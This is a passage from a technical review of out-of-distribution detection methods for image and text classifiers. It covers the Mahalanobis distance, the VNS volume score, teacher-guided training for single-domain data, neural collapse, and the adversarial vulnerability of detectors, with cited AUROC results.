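A calculation shows why it matters so much. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, considers known features with a Gaussian distribution and novel features with the same distribution shifted by $\Delta$. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance then depends only on the length of the shift in standard deviations, $\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert$, and not on its direction. But the distance also adds up the ordinary variation in every other direction, which can drown out the shift. For a shift of 3 standard deviations and a detector that uses $k$ directions including the shift, the AUROC is approximately

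$$\Phi\left(\frac{9}{\sqrt{4k+36}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A linear oracle that knows the direction of the shift gets $\Phi(3/\sqrt2)$.

| What the detector uses | AUROC if this includes the shift | AUROC if it misses the shift |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 directions | 56% | Not applicable |
| 32 directions | 76% | 50% |
| The exact direction and sign of the shift | 98% | 50% |

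A volume score that uses all the features has the same dilution problem as the first row, since every direction contributes equally to the average leverage. The rank-one gain in VNS avoids this by using one direction per class, but it is much less sensitive to the other directions. Known data alone aren't enough to identify which directions will separate the next novel class, whichever score is used.

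Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to ResNet-50 features and then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix. The fit to known data got worse, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. A larger ridge in a volume score has a similar effect on leverage because it reduces the extra weight on directions with small eigenvalues. At least on this test, that extra weight made detection worse overall.

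### Why combining features with logits doesn't remove the limit

VNS combines class gains with the classifier's probabilities, which might let each catch inputs the other misses. Li and colleagues tested this idea by adding normalised Mahalanobis and softmax-confidence scores. The sum helped some networks on textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, an established detector that combines logits with a feature residual, didn't consistently beat the simpler scores either.

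Logits share the limits of the features they are computed from. They also reflect the classifier's uncertainty, which can be high for ordinary inputs such as ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Logit scores separated these known images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Pasarkar and Dieng's own tests of hybrids also gave mixed results. Multiplying GEN by the kernel PCA score raised GEN's average AUROC from 84.6% to 87.4% on ResNet-50, but lowered it from 85.3% to 84.7% on ViT-B/16 and from 86.2% to 85.4% on Swin-T. The probability weights in VNS worked better on the same networks. A hybrid can make better use of the information in $h$, but it can't add information the network never extracted.

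### Useful detection doesn't have to be perfect

The wrong-questions argument shows that some novel inputs will escape, but a detector that catches most novel inputs can still be useful. Balachandran compared a linear classifier trained on OOD labels to the best of three detectors that had none, in 19 settings covering images, text and scanned documents. The gap in AUROC was 0.1 percentage points for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 2 to 10 points for most near-OOD tests. It reached 29 points in the hardest case, newsgroup posts about Mac hardware.

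These gaps are rough because the labelled classifier used 77 numbers describing how the network responds to internal disturbances, whereas two of the three detectors used the ordinary features. In one setting, a detector without labels scored 2 points higher than the labelled classifier. The absolute results are still encouraging. For a document classifier trained without memos, the Mahalanobis distance detected memos with an AUROC of 93.7%, which is high enough to help decide which documents a person should check.

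Balachandran also found that a badly constructed test can make a detector appear to fail. A detector based on the 77 numbers had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos when they were treated as novel but left in the training data and the reference set. After he removed them from both and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. The same mistake would make a test of a spectral score misleading, because the "novel" class would have helped shape the score's eigenvectors.

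Better features help these scores detect more novel inputs, but some still escape. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that softmax confidence accepted 77% of novel images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data. With the largest logit as the score, the share fell from 80% to 45%. Even on the larger network, the linear oracle had an error of more than 5%, and the best existing detector did much worse than the oracle.

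Pretraining helps partly because the network has already been trained on the "novel" classes. ImageNet-OOD is a subset of ImageNet-21K, and detection improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. This helps an operator who expects those classes, but it is weaker evidence about detecting classes that were absent from pretraining.

Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "anything else" class. It recognised bottles and cans as novel but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

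### When all the training images come from one domain

The effect of the first premise is clearest when every known class comes from the same visual domain, such as microscope slides of tissue. The classes all share the same staining, texture and camera. Features that describe these properties don't help separate the classes, so training doesn't push the classifier to keep them, even though they would make a satellite photograph easy to recognise as foreign.

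*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that a fully compressed representation contains no information about domain features that are independent of the class. The proof applies only to the training distribution, so a real network may still respond to an image from another domain. It also assumes complete compression, which may not happen in practice.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) measures the compression on eight single-domain datasets using the effective rank, which applies the order-1 Vendi Score formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, scaled to sum to 1. On six of the datasets, the effective rank of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features was within 15% of the number of training classes. For colon tissue, with six training classes, it was 5.2.

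The proposed remedy, teacher-guided training, uses DINOv2, a network pretrained on many kinds of image, as the teacher:

1. Compute the teacher's feature vector $t(x)$ for each training image, along with the overall mean $\mu$ and the mean of each class.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means. If $P$ projects onto those directions, the remainder is $r(x) = (I-P)(t(x)-\mu)$, which keeps information such as style and texture.
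3. Train the classifier as usual, but also train a small extra module to predict $r(x)$ from the classifier's features. The additional loss is 1 minus the cosine between the prediction and $r(x)$.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra module after training, so that using the classifier takes no extra computation.

The classifier can lower the additional loss only by keeping some of the information it would otherwise discard. For colon tissue, the effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1. The next table gives average results for the Mahalanobis distance on the eight datasets. The first figure in each cell is the share of known images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the novel images, and the second is the AUROC.

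| Features | Novel images from another domain | Unseen classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% / 91.2% | 70.1% / 72.4% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.9% / 95.6% | 59.1% / 77.6% |
| DINOv2 teacher alone | 1.1% / 99.6% | 81.2% / 62.3% |

Teacher-guided training nearly halved the false alarms when the task was to detect images from other domains. But 59% of known images were still wrongly flagged when the task was to detect unseen classes from the same domain. That task is harder and probably matters more to a pathologist, who is more likely to encounter an unfamiliar tissue type than an image from another domain. The teacher alone was almost perfect on other domains but the worst of the three on unseen classes. An operator who can run two networks might therefore use the teacher for the first task and the classifier for the second.

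The collapse wasn't complete even with ordinary training. In 38 of 40 train-test splits, novel images had more energy outside the main class directions than known images. A volume score with a small ridge can amplify this leftover energy, which barely changes the alignment with a top eigenvector. Volume scores should therefore have an advantage here, unlike in the ImageNet-OOD experiment.

The results for two related detectors fit this expectation. With ordinary training, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 25.6% of known images in the other-domain tests. NCI, which compares the input with one direction per class much like VNS, wrongly flagged 44.8%. Teacher guidance lowered NCI's rate to 28.1%. VNS was not among the eight detectors tested, but it would probably benefit too.

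### Does forcing classes to be compact help?

These results might suggest that compact classes always hurt detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports supporting evidence from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. The penalty raised classification accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%.

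The evidence is weak. The comparison used one random seed, and the 1.2-point difference in AUROC is not much larger than the ±0.85-point spread of the CenterLoss version over five seeds. The detector also included a small network trained on noise and real house-number images, so the result may not carry over to a purely post-hoc score.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found the opposite pattern when they compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger neural collapse, and therefore tighter classes, were better for OOD detection (correlation 0.77) and worse for learning new classes (−0.60). Layers differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that collapse caused the better detection. But they then used the pattern to design a network that keeps features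 varied in its main part and makes them compact near the output, and it did well at both tasks.

The findings are compatible if we measure the shift relative to the spread of known data, $\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert$. Compact training shrinks the spread, which helps if novel inputs stay where they were. If it also erases the features in which novel inputs differ, $\Delta$ may shrink more than the spread does, making detection worse. The second outcome seems more likely in a single-domain classifier. For VNS, a more compact class has a larger top eigenvalue and a more reliable leading direction, but this can't compensate for novel inputs that move towards the same direction.

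### Settings chosen on noise images

Pasarkar and Dieng choose their settings on noise images, and these settings may not suit the novel inputs a deployed system encounters. This is a concern because, in Li and colleagues' experiment with principal components, the best choice for one kind of novel image was a poor choice for others.

VNS does well on ImageNet with these settings, and one of Ray's results is also mildly reassuring, although he concludes that noise alone is insufficient. His small detection network averaged 93.8% AUROC when trained on noise alone and 93.7% when he added real house numbers. Both figures come from a single seed and from easy or moderately hard test sets.

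A more realistic check would treat one known class as novel, removing it from both the classifier's training data and the reference set. If the class stayed in the training data, the network would learn features for recognising it, and the test would probably be too easy. The operator would therefore have to retrain the network for each held-out class, which gives up some of the convenience of a post-hoc detector.

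### Deliberately altered inputs

None of the inputs in the tests above were designed to fool the detector. An adversary can make small changes to an image that push its score in the wrong direction. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) found that such changes lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 98.0% to 41.3%, and that of the relative Mahalanobis distance from 97.1% to 71.8%.

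*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) studies a different threat, in which the changes target the classifier and the detector should notice them. Of 16 post-hoc detectors, it rates only the two Mahalanobis versions as even partly robust.

Neither study includes VNS or RankFeat. Pasarkar and Dieng warn that OOD detectors can fail under adversarial conditions, but they report no adversarial test of their own method. VNS uses the same kind of features and probabilities as the detectors that failed, so there is little reason to expect it to be safer. Poisoned reference data would be a separate risk, since VNS assumes a clean reference set.
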